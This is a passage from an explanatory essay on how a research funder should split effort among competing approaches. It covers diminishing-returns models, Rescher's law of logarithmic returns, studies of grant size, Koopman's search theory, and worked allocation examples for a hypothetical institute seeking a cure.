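Cotton-Barratt names several cases in which the logarithmic model is wrong, including problems that need a known minimum of routine work. Suppose a cure needs 1,000 researcher-years of clinical trials, plus a discovery that will take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Doubling total effort from 500 to 1,000 researcher-years then gives no chance of a cure, though the early work may still attract money for the trials. Increasing effort from 1,000 to 1,100 gives a one in three chance.

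The opposite case is a problem with a known slow method. If testing every compound in existence would certainly find the cure after 100,000 researcher-years, the only uncertainty is whether there is a quicker way. Returns may be roughly logarithmic at low levels of effort, but they make a large jump when the slow method finishes. The logarithmic formula would give the last stretch of work almost no value.

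A problem may also be impossible, so a funder must multiply the marginal chance by the probability that a solution exists, and that probability falls as work fails. Suppose the institute starts with even odds that a cure exists. The first 100 years had a two in three chance of failing if a cure exists and were certain to fail if none does. After 100 failed years, the probability that a cure exists is 0.4, and the marginal chance is 0.4 × 0.0022, or about 0.0009.

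People can also often see that success isn't close. Nobody thinks another $100 spent on fusion today will finish the work, but a logarithmic model gives it some chance of doing so. Cotton-Barratt considers this problem less serious than it looks, because extra work now is valuable mainly for making a later solution arrive sooner.

### How much tractability can vary

Funders who compare problems often multiply three factors, which are the problem's scale, its neglectedness, and its tractability, or how readily it yields to effort. Cotton-Barratt derived almost the same product from the box model. The benefit of an extra dollar is roughly the yearly benefit of a solution, divided by the field's yearly spending, times a tractability term. That term is the chance of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches some future level, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of that level to the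 effort so far.

The logarithm keeps tractability from varying much. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, yearly spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total work reaches 100 times the work done so far. An extra dollar then returns about $22. If reaching the same odds took 10,000 times the work done so far, the return would fall only to $11. The logarithm can hardly change the return by more than about a factor of ten, but the return can still be very low if the problem is unlikely to be solvable.

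A later argument uses this to put a limit on how much problems differ in tractability. Tractability here is the chance that one doubling of resources solves the problem, and 10%, the figure in the institute's box, is taken as typical. A problem one tenth as tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so even a thousandfold increase in resources, or ten doublings, would bring only a 10% chance of success. Most problems that people can solve at all are probably easier than that. A problem ten times as tractable as the typical one would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100%, a hundredfold range.

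Under the box model, this range is generous. A chance of 1% per doubling would require the highest plausible difficulty to be about 10^30 times the lowest. If the highest is between a hundred and a million times the lowest, the chance per doubling is between 15% and 5%. So if one problem is 300 times as important as another, a funder needs unusually strong grounds to judge it 100 times less tractable, which would cancel most of that advantage.

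The argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic at the present level of effort, that the problem is solvable, and that somebody has a plan of attack. Teleportation may be impossible, and there may be no plan for achieving it. Returns to clearing a heap of rubbish are not logarithmic, because each extra worker removes about the same amount. Efforts to steer human culture over the very long term could well differ by far more than a hundredfold, because there is little feedback on what works.

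Badly neglected problems are also doubtful cases. People may neglect a problem because they see no way to make progress on it, or because no organization exists that could spend the money. And if nobody has worked on an approach, its tractability in this sense is undefined, because doubling zero effort leaves zero.

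## What has been measured about returns to research

The box model predicts roughly logarithmic returns. The cleanest test would be to give the same unsolved problem to many separate institutes, some with ten researchers and some with a hundred, and count how many of each size solved it. Nobody has run that experiment with human researchers. People have instead studied the history of whole fields, the output of scientists with large and small grants, and, most recently, AI systems working on open problems in mathematics.

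### The law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher started from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Suppose a field's total effort doubles every 15 years and the field makes 30 first-rate discoveries in each 15-year period. Each doubling of effort then adds 30 discoveries, so the number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort.

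This inference holds only if the extra effort produced the discoveries. If discoveries came at two a year regardless of spending, perhaps because each depended on the one before, the history would look the same, but an extra researcher would add nothing. The count also depends on somebody's judgement of which discoveries are first-rate.

Cotton-Barratt arrived at the law through theory and then looked for cases that fit it. One is that the total number of new drugs approved in the US has grown roughly linearly, while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Stricter approval rules could produce the same pattern, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

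Another case is the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Logarithmic returns would explain this if manufacturers put effort into learning in proportion to what they produce, and if the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs which each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter. Both assumptions are plausible, but they can't be tested with cost figures, and larger factories also lower costs without any research.

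Cotton-Barratt also shows how a funder could estimate returns under the law. If total resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in resources adds 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy, or about 14 months per doubling. The calculation treats the whole improvement as a result of research, including any part that came from higher incomes or less smoking.

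In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law fitted both sciences except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, four times the effort gives twice the results, and the marginal return falls by 29% with each doubling of total effort, compared with 50% under the logarithmic law.

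The ratio of results to effort fluctuated a great deal, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles. Cotton-Barratt also notes that counting great names is a doubtful way to measure progress. If historians recognize only a limited number per generation, the count will level off whatever the field achieves. When Wagner-Döbler looked at new theorems, formulas and axioms in mathematics instead of leading contributors, returns were constant or increasing. Returns diminished only for the rarer and more valuable kind of output, which is closer to what an institute looking for a cure wants.

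### The rising cost of steady progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, contains the best-known modern measurements. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil reports that the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the US in 2020 and found the same trend.

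An early reply, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. It would hardly be surprising, on this view, if the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million, took 25 times as many researchers (the reply's figure) as the first, from 1 to 2. Measured by the density each researcher added, productivity had risen more than a million times.

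Both calculations are right, and they differ only in the unit of output. Returns to chip research are close to logarithmic if output is measured in doublings of density, but they have increased enormously if it is measured in density. A funder therefore has to decide which unit reflects the benefit before using such data to estimate a return function. For the institute, the benefit is a cure, and neither unit translates directly into a chance of finding one.

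Data of this kind also measure progress toward a goal across all methods combined, while a funder dividing effort needs to know the returns to each approach. Chip makers could switch methods when an old one stopped yielding improvements, and the industry's record includes the gains from each new method. Returns to any single method therefore probably fell faster than the 18-fold figure suggests.

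### Larger grants

Many researchers have studied whether bigger grants yield proportionally greater returns. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, searched 3,567 database records and examined 92 papers, of which 24 had data on grant size and research performance. In most of the 24, returns stagnated or diminished above a certain grant size, which varied by field and country. Nearly half of the 92 papers cover medicine, and more than half focus on the US or Canada.

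*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that researchers published more as their total public funding rose, but that each additional dollar added less, at least for sums below $1 million. Mongeon (2016) studied 12,720 Québec researchers and found that those with the most money did not stand out in output or impact. Many studies find diminishing returns even though talented people tend to win more money, which should make large grants look better than they are.

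*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014), by contrast, used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at others. Some groups were too small and would have benefited from growing. This fits the common argument that a laboratory needs a critical mass of people and equipment. Groups that are already large could still have diminishing returns.

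Grant studies are hard for the institute to apply because a professor with twice the money still has the same number of hours. A funder can avoid that limit by paying a second professor to work on the same approach. Returns to the approach diminish instead because its good ideas run out or several people pursue the same ones. Grant studies therefore support spreading money across more people, but not necessarily across more approaches, since those people could all be working on antivirals.

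### Who gets the money

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated how much more American academics would produce if funders divided the existing money differently. Because knowledge can't be counted directly, they asked professors at about 150 institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. A professor who would give up much more than similar colleagues presumably expects to achieve more with the funding. The authors used a model of how researchers spend their time to turn these answers into estimates of productivity.

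By these estimates, a researcher at the 90th percentile of productivity expects to produce about 30 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th, even after adjusting for field and other characteristics. In the model, the best division of existing money and duties within each major field raises total output by about 160%. Achieving the same gain under the current division would take about 40% more funding, or roughly $14 billion a year. The extra money could do this partly because researchers with guaranteed funding spend less time fundraising.

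The authors treat these figures as plausible upper bounds. The answers concern hypothetical choices and reflect what researchers believe about themselves before doing the work. The division that maximizes output reduces the spread of research budgets by about 18%, so the gain comes from matching money and time to the right people rather than from making large grants larger.

The study assumes a production function in which doubling both a researcher's money and research time doubles output, so it does not measure how returns diminish. Under that function, doubling the money alone raises output by between 15% and 52% for about four in five researchers, depending on how much their work relies on funding. Like the grant studies, these figures describe one person with limited time and do not measure how crowded an approach is.

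### Returns to AI research

AI research has grown fast enough for economists to estimate its returns over a few years instead of a century. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input has produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). To get this figure, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at AI companies, where headcount has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

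The central figure pools four measures of efficiency. The table shows the result of dividing each one separately by the same growth in staff.

| Measure of efficiency progress | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.36 |
| Less computing power needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 1.15 |
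| Less computing power needed to reach a fixed performance in image recognition | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on their scale | 0.10 |

The last figure is so low because many improvements help only when developers also use more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements, a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly cautions that existing estimates of returns may credit researchers with some gains that came from more computing power, since research and computing power grew together.

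Tadepalli also had to compare different periods, because the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022 and the price figures run from April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli collects earlier estimates too, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Most of these estimates have ranges that include 1.

A return of about 1 means that efficiency has grown roughly in proportion to cumulative research. The number of times efficiency has doubled therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of cumulative research, as with computer chips. In the model, returns can diminish because researchers duplicate work and because good ideas become scarcer, but the data show only the combined effect. That is a serious gap for a funder deciding whether to hire ten people this year or one a year for ten years, because only the first plan risks much duplication.

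None of this measures progress in AI safety, where the evidence on adding researchers is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares of MIRI has described trying several ways to get people who can lead research to work in one direction and finish much sooner, but none succeeded. A reader replied that managing people is a separate skill, and that a good researcher should expect to fail at it several times. A few failed attempts are too little evidence to establish how returns to alignment research diminish, but they are a reason to doubt that four times as many people would finish in a quarter of the time.

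### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics should be easier to measure, because it has lists of open problems and clear standards for when one is solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months, during a wave of results by AI systems. That is more than were solved in all of 1992 to 2025, and the rate was at least 70 times the earlier average.

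Anyone who had estimated the difficulty of these problems from their history would have been badly wrong. Decades of failure by mathematicians were good evidence that another year of similar work would also fail, but much weaker evidence that a new kind of researcher that could try many approaches quickly would fail.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. So the AI systems also succeeded on problems that took more than a search for a counterexample.

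Experts also misjudged which steps would come first. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis (recounted in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The full proof followed about six weeks later.

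The count of 32 still can't determine a return function, because nobody recorded the effort. Solving 32% of the list would take a ninefold increase in total effort if each doubling solves 10%, and a more than 80-fold increase if each doubling solves 5%. The new systems may also have changed the return function, so that an hour of work achieves more than it used to. Without a way to convert computing time into mathematician-years, the count fits any of these explanations. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from a group that evaluates AI systems, had already called acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to benchmark.

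OpenAI's October release comes closer to a measurement. According to Leech and colleagues, the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. About 63% of those results were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. The average computing time was three hours per result, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, describes this as the average for each solution found, so it leaves out the time spent on the roughly 3,600 problems without a released result. The result on the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure.

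Even if the model had spent exactly three hours on every problem, that would give only one point on the curve of problems solved against time. If every problem had the same constant chance of being solved in each hour, three more hours on each unsolved problem would raise the share solved from 9.3% to 17.7%. If the model instead solved the same number of problems in each doubling of time, starting from one minute, the extra hours would raise the share only to 10.5%. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by publishing how many problems the model had solved after one hour, two hours and so on, with the failures included.

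### Which curve to assume

A funder can describe most of these patterns with one number, b. Let z be the total effort on an approach, including relevant earlier work, and let the marginal return be proportional to 1/z^b. Returns are constant if b is 0, follow a square-root law if b is 0.5, and are logarithmic if b is 1. The table shows how much of the marginal return remains as total effort grows.

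| b | After 2 times the effort | After 4 times | After 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 71% | 50% | 32% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 13% | 3% |

For a mature field, the best default is logarithmic returns, with b plausibly between 0.5 and 1.5. The upper end allows for ideas running out faster within a single approach than across the whole field. For a new field, the square-root law is a reasonable default, with b between 0 and 1. Confidence in that default should be low, because it is based on one study of two nineteenth-century sciences. Values below 0 are also possible if a team has not yet reached critical mass. Nobody has established when a new field becomes mature, so a funder who can't tell which kind a field is should try both defaults.

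These ranges cover only the shape of the curve. The size of the return is at least as uncertain, since even in AI research measures of it differ by more than a factor of ten. A funder should allow for at least that much uncertainty in an approach with no track record.

Some decisions are the same despite this uncertainty. Suppose the antiviral search has had ten times as much total effort as either of the other two approaches, which are otherwise similar. Its target is twice as likely as B's, so the next researcher should join B if b is above 0.3, which it is under both defaults. Gene therapy's target is only a sixth as likely as the antiviral target, so gene therapy is the better choice of those two only if b is above 0.78. The next researcher should therefore choose gene therapy under logarithmic returns but antivirals under the square-root law.

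## Calculating the best split

The next researcher should work on the approach where they would add the most. Applying the same rule to every current researcher gives the best split of the whole staff.

Suppose one more researcher on A would raise the chance of a cure by 3 percentage points, and losing one from B would lower it by 2. Moving someone from B to A then raises the chance by about 1 point. As people move, A becomes more crowded and B less so, which brings the two figures closer together until they are equal and no further move helps. C's figure can stay below the others if nobody works on it, because there is nobody to move off it. C remains empty as long as its first researcher would add less than the last one on A or B.

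Under the equal-marginal-value rule, every approach that gets effort must have the same value of p × f′(x), where p is the target probability and f′(x) is the slope of the return function at the current level of effort, x. An approach gets no effort if its first-unit value, p × f′(0), is below that shared value.

The rule also follows from calculus. The institute wants to maximize the sum of p × f(x) over all approaches, with the efforts adding up to a fixed total N. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing something under a constraint, attaches a price λ to each unit of effort:

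L = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) − λ (Σ xᵢ − N)

At the maximum, the slope of L with respect to each positive xᵢ is zero, so pᵢ fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ. For an approach that gets no effort, pᵢ fᵢ′(0) only has to be no greater than λ, because effort can't be negative. λ is how much one more unit of total effort would add to the chance of success.

The institute's slowly falling returns have a slope of 10.5 − x points, where x is the number of researchers on an approach. With ten researchers in total, setting 0.6 × (10.5 − x) for A equal to 0.3 × (10.5 − x) for B gives 6.8 researchers for A and 3.2 for B. The marginal value they share, λ, is 2.2 points. C gets nobody because its first-unit value, 1.05 points, is below λ. Rounded to whole people, the split is seven, three and none, which did best of all 66 divisions.

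*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) gives a proof that doesn't use slopes. It subtracts λ points from an approach's chance of success for each researcher assigned to it, and gives each approach the number of researchers, x, that leaves the largest remainder, p × f(x) − λx. Any other split of the same staff has the same total subtracted and no larger remainder on any approach, so it can't have a higher total chance of success. The proof also suggests a way to calculate the split, which is to try a value of λ, add up the researchers assigned, and raise λ if there are too many or lower it if there are too few.

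### From pendulums to submarines

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked for the US Coast Survey, published the rule in 1879 in *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (reprinted in *Operations Research* as Peirce, 1967). He wanted to know how to divide time and money among several measurements. More observations make a result more accurate, but each improvement costs more than the last and is worth less. Peirce called the ratio of benefit to cost a study's "economic urgency". As Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* explains, the total benefit is greatest when every study has the same urgency. Peirce's worked example was how long to swing a reversible pendulum with the heavy end up and how long with the heavy end down.

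In a later passage, now online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce advises researchers to begin with the most rewarding study and continue until it is "no more than equally remunerative with the commencement of another". They should then pursue both at rates that keep them equally rewarding, until a third is worth starting.

Wible (1994) suggests in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* that modern scientific work in economics may have begun with this note. According to Mapping Ignorance, the note went almost unnoticed until Rescher, the philosopher behind the law of logarithmic returns, took it up in the 1970s. Peirce's rule does not include the target probability. It assumes that every study yields something and that only the accuracy of the result is uncertain.

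During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman and colleagues in a US Navy research group brought probabilities into the calculation when they studied how to find submarines. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, describes Koopman's simplest problem. A submarine is in one of two regions, with a known probability for each, and a searcher who can travel only a limited distance must decide how far to travel in each region.

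A searcher looking for a submarine who can see a strip of width W and travels a distance L sweeps an area of W × L. On a random path, the strip increasingly crosses water already searched, so the chance of finding the submarine in a region of area A is 1 − e^(−WL/A). Sweeping a total area equal to A on such a path finds the submarine only 63% of the time. Engler considers the random path a conservative but realistic assumption, since navigation errors make every search partly random.

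Koopman's formula is the saturating return function with W/A in place of k and miles of travel in place of researchers. The submarine being in a particular region corresponds to a particular approach's target being true. The size of a region matters as much as its probability. If there is a 40% chance that the submarine is in a region of 100 square miles and a 60% chance that it is in one of 600 square miles, it is better to start in the smaller region, because each mile of travel covers a larger fraction of it.

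After a confidential wartime report, Koopman published *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953), which described dividing limited effort between two related tasks as a general problem that constantly arises in operations research. Koopman (1957) then treated the search problem as an extension of it. In *The Theory of Search* (1958), Charnes and Cooper restated the problem as one of convex programming, a branch of optimization in which any solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. Engler credits them with a method that a computer could carry out.

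The exponential formula suits a patrol better than it suits prospecting for minerals or oil. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961), written at the oil company Esso, extended the solution to other return functions. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives a modern version for any return function whose slope is positive and falls steadily. As with the institute, each option that receives effort gets enough to bring p × f′(x) down to a common level, and options that start below that level get none.

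### Constant, square-root and logarithmic returns

With constant returns, the slopes never change, so moving people between approaches can't make the slopes equal. If the approaches have the same slope, everybody should work on the one most likely to be right. Otherwise, everybody should work on the one with the highest first-unit value.

If the slope is proportional to 1/z^b, where z is the total effort on an approach, including relevant earlier work, then the rule requires p/z^b to be the same for every approach, so z must be proportional to p^(1/b). The table shows the resulting shares for the institute's three approaches, assuming earlier work is negligible.

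| b | Return function | A (p = 0.6) | B (p = 0.3) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Square root | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | Steeper than logarithmic | 52% | 33% | 16% |

The proportional split is right for one particular return function, the logarithmic one, provided that progress on every approach is equally fast. If each doubling of effort on gene therapy achieved twice as much as a doubling on the others, gene therapy would count as though its target probability were 0.2, and its share would rise from 10% to 18%.

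The proportional split is also a good approximation when b is somewhat different. If returns follow the square-root law, it produces 97% of the best split's expected value, compared with 88% for putting everybody on A and 85% for an even split. A funder who knows only that b is probably between 0.5 and 1 would lose very little by using the proportional split.

Under logarithmic returns, the best split makes each approach's total effort, a + x, proportional to p, where a is the head start each approach has from earlier work. With ten new researchers and a head start of one researcher-year for each approach, the total is 13, and the new researchers are split 6.8, 2.9 and 0.3. With a head start of five each, the total is 25 and gene therapy's share is 2.5, less than the five it already has, so it gets no new researchers. Recalculating for the other two approaches gives them 8.3 and 1.7. Splitting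 the new effort in proportion to p is right only when the new effort is much larger than the old.

### Saturating returns

With saturating returns, 1 − e^(−kx), the slope is k·e^(−kx). Setting p·k·e^(−kx) equal to λ and solving for x gives

x = (1/k) · ln(p·k/λ), or zero if that is negative

The logarithm is negative exactly when the first-unit value, p·k, is below λ.

With two approaches, λ cancels out. Subtracting one x from the other leaves a gap of (1/k)·ln(p₁/p₂), and the two must add up to N. The first approach therefore gets

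n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Kitcher published this formula in 1990 for chemists choosing between two methods. It is Koopman's solution for two regions of equal size. Hong's version for a search is ½ × [E + ln(p/(1 − p))], where E is the total effort, and it is identical to Kitcher's when k is 1 and the probabilities add up to 1. Under both formulas, the second approach gets any researchers only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Kitcher interprets this to mean that division is worthwhile when the workforce is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when their prospects are similar.

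For the institute, let k be 0.1 again. The gap between A and B is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 researchers, so the first 6.9 all go to A. After that, A and B share each new person's time equally, so ten researchers split 8.5 and 1.5. At that point λ is 2.6 points, while the first-unit value of gene therapy (C) is only 1, so C gets nobody. C becomes worth starting when the staff reaches about 29, with 18 on A and 11 on B. From then on, all three share new people equally, so forty researchers split 21.6 to A, 14.7 to B and 3.7 to C.

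The table compares the best split with three simpler ones.

| Researchers | Best split (A / B / C) | Best | All on A | Proportional | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 20.2% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 8.5 / 1.5 / 0 | 38.5% | 37.9% | 35.8% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 13.5 / 6.5 / 0 | 58.8% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| 40 | 21.6 / 14.7 / 3.7 | 79.3% | 58.9% | 78.8% | 73.6% |
| 100 | 41.6 / 34.7 / 23.7 | 97.2% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

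A small institute should concentrate on the likeliest approach and a large one should spread out, even if they agree completely about the causes of the illness. With ten people, assigning everyone to A lowers the chance of success by about half a point compared with the best split. With forty, it lowers it by 20 points, because the last people on A have almost nothing left to find. With a hundred, even the equal split beats the proportional one, since each approach is close to certain to succeed if its target is the right one, and most of the remaining risk is in gene therapy.

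Small errors in the split hardly matter. If ten researchers are split in the best way, moving one from A to B lowers the chance of a cure by about a quarter of a percentage point, and moving two lowers it by about one point. The loss grows with the square of the error, because the first person moved adds nearly as much to the chance of a cure on B as on A. Rounding the best split to eight and two lowers the chance by about 0.06 of a point. Since nobody knows p or k to two decimal places, the institute has little reason to argue over whether to put eight people on A or nine.

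Hong gives another example. An object is in the first of two regions with probability 2/3, but the searcher divides the effort as though the probability were 0.8. With enough total effort for an even split to succeed 86.5% of the time, the best split succeeds 87.2% of the time, and the searcher's split succeeds 86.5% of the time, the same as an even split.

But if the object is actually in the first region, the searcher's split had a 93% chance of finding it, and the best split only 90%. Hong uses such cases to show that the best plan by a searcher's own probabilities can be worse than another plan given the object's actual location, and that only a searcher who already knows the location can avoid this. A funder therefore can't judge a past split just by how much of the money went to the approach that turned out to be right, because putting all of it on that approach would always look best.

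The approaches may also differ in how fast they respond to effort. Hong considers two equally likely regions, one of which can be searched twice as fast as the other. In the institute's units, let the slower approach have a k of 0.1 and the faster one 0.2. The best split assigns the first 3.5 researchers to the faster approach. With about 14 researchers, the two approaches get equal numbers, and with 40, the slower approach gets 24 and the faster one 16. Ease of progress is a reason to fund an approach early, but a large program uses up the easy progress sooner and puts most of its people on the slower approach.

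### When returns rise before they fall

All these solutions assume that each researcher on an approach adds less than the one before. When returns are S-shaped, the split that equalizes marginal values can be the worst one instead of the best.

Kitcher's example uses a curve that reaches a method's full prospects once M people are working on it. With a fraction s of those people, the chance of success is p × (3s² − 2s³). Kitcher finds that the best division depends on how M compares with the total staff:

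- If the staff is more than twice M, there are enough people to bring both methods to their full prospects, and any division that does so is equally good.
- If the staff is between M and twice M, the better method should get somewhat fewer than M people. The last few would add almost nothing there, while the other method may be on the steep part of its curve.
- If the staff is M or fewer, everybody should work on the better method.

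Leaving gene therapy aside, suppose the institute's ten researchers can work on A or B. If M is 8, the best split is 6.9 people on A and 3.1 on B, with a 67% chance of a cure. Giving A its full eight people would lower that to 65%. If M is 12.5, the equal-marginal-value rule holds at 1.6 people on A and 8.4 on B, but that split has only a 25% chance of a cure, the lowest possible. Putting all ten on A has a 54% chance. The rule fails here because each person added to A makes the next one there more useful, and this effect is stronger than the diminishing returns on B. A small move in either direction therefore makes the marginal returns unequal, and moving further the same way keeps raising the chance of a cure.

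When returns are S-shaped, the rule still helps to find candidate splits, but it doesn't identify the best one. Putting all ten people on B also satisfies the rule, because the first person on A would add nothing, but it gives only a 27% chance of a cure. The institute has to calculate the chance of a cure for every split that satisfies the rule and choose the split with the highest chance.

Concentrating researchers on one approach also works better when research has to happen in two stages. Suppose each stage of each of the three approaches is a search with a k of 0.1. With ten researchers, putting everybody on A gives a 15.9% chance of a cure, while the proportional split gives 8.5%. Spreading people out nearly halves the chance of success because hardly anyone gets through the first stage.

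How an institute should allocate people as its budget grows also depends on the type of returns. With diminishing returns, it can hire people one at a time, send each to the approach where they add most, and reach the best split without moving anyone. In Richardson's account of search theory, a plan that makes the best use of each added unit of effort is then also the best plan for the total. With the two-stage returns, all of the first 37 researchers belong on A, but when the 38th arrives, the best split becomes 27 on A and 11 on B. An institute that only considers where to put the next person would not start B at the right time. It has to consider moving a whole team, because one person alone on B achieves almost nothing.

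### Does an 80% belief deserve all the effort?

In an online discussion of AI risk, one person thought that someone who considers disaster 80% likely by default should put all their effort into work that assumes this is true. Another would work on both possibilities, with more effort on the likelier one, because each strategy probably has diminishing returns.

In the first person's analogy, you guess a series of random digits that are "1" 80% of the time and "0" otherwise, and the best strategy is always to guess "1". But this game has constant returns, like the two buttons in the probability-matching experiments. Consider a different game with a single hidden digit, drawn with the same probabilities, where you win if you name it at least once in ten guesses. Guessing "1" ten times wins 80% of the time, while guessing "1" nine times and "0" once always wins. The best strategy changes because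 correct guesses after the first add nothing.

The best split depends on the number of researchers as well as on how likely each scenario is. With saturating returns, a k of 0.1, and an 80% belief in one scenario, all the effort should go to that scenario if there are fewer than about 14 researchers. Its share falls to 80% at 23 researchers, 67% at 40, and 57% at 100. Someone deciding how to spend only their own time may well be right to put all of it into the likelier scenario, but a large funder with the same beliefs would be wrong to fund only that one.

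The second person proposed a model in which the first hour on a strategy produces as much as the next two hours together, and as much as the next four after that. They took this to mean logarithmic returns and concluded that effort should be proportional to probability. But the total value after x hours in this model is log₂(1 + x), as if each strategy had already received an hour of work. If the likelier strategy has an 80% chance of being right, it should get all of the first three hours, 8.6 hours out of ten, or 80.6 out of a hundred. The proportional split is therefore nearly right for any project longer than a day or two.

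They then suggested a more general rule, that each project's share of the effort should equal the probability that it is the best one available. They limited this rule to cases where returns are logarithmic at about the same rate and the best project is several times better than the next. The second condition is essential. Suppose that, for the same effort, one project is certain to produce 10 units of value, while another has a 60% chance of producing 11 and otherwise produces nothing. The second project has a 60% chance of being the best, so the rule gives it 60% of the effort. But its expected value is only 6.6 units, and under logarithmic returns the shares should be proportional to expected value, which gives it about 40%. The two rules agree for the institute, because work on a wrong approach is worth nothing.

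By the end of the exchange, the two had moved closer together. The first person still thought that all present effort should go to the 80% project. But they expected returns to diminish and the 80% figure to change with new information, so that about 80% of the time would go to that project over the long run. Learning from early work is a separate reason to try several approaches, and it can apply even when returns are constant.

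### Diversifying without risk aversion

People often defend a mixed portfolio of research by comparing it with investment, where putting all the money into the option with the highest expected value means losing everything if that option fails. One person who replied to such an argument about AI safety called the analogy mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible outcomes, and accept a lower average return in exchange. In AI safety, the commenter argued, the goal is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so what matters is how returns change as people join each field.

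The reply is right about problems that people either solve or don't. The institute either finds a cure or doesn't, so anyone who wants a cure will prefer the split with the higher chance of finding one, however much they dislike risk. With the constant returns of 5 points per researcher, putting all ten on A gives a 30% chance of a cure, and splitting them seven and three gives 25.5%. The seven-three split has lower variance only because it is more likely to fail, just as a plan with no chance of success would have no variance.

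Risk aversion can affect the choice of split when success comes in degrees. A foundation that would have to close after five years without results might reasonably accept fewer discoveries on average for a better chance of making some. But it would choose that split in order to survive, and its choice doesn't show that the split produces more knowledge.

The mathematics is the same for investing and research, which partly explains the analogy's appeal. An investor who values every doubling of wealth equally, and who must bet everything on the cause of the illness with the same payout per pound for each cause, would put 60% on a virus, 30% on the immune system and 10% on a faulty gene, which is the proportional split. But the logarithm describes how much the investor values extra money, whereas for the institute it describes how much extra work achieves. A funder with no aversion to risk would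 therefore still spread effort across approaches if returns diminish fast enough. One who hates risk should still concentrate effort if returns don't diminish that fast and the only possible outcomes are success and failure.

The same reply added two considerations that the institute's example leaves out. The first is that people differ in what they are good at. The writer reported being much more productive at interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, than at anything else they had tried. The rule covers this if f′ describes the particular person. At the institute, where A's target is twice as likely as B's, someone who would make more than twice as much progress on B should work on B, even if nobody else is working on either.

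The other is that returns in a small field may still be rising. Research is very hard for someone alone in a field, and alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. If so, and there are only enough people to bring one approach to maturity, they should all work on the approach most likely to matter. How many people that takes is an empirical question, and the reply left open where diminishing returns begin.

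## When approaches overlap, depend on each other or are misjudged

The split of seven, three and none is best for the institute only if work on a wrong approach achieves nothing, no two approaches can both succeed, and the target probabilities are right. Many real programs violate at least one of these conditions, and depending on how they do, the best split may give the favorite more or less effort.

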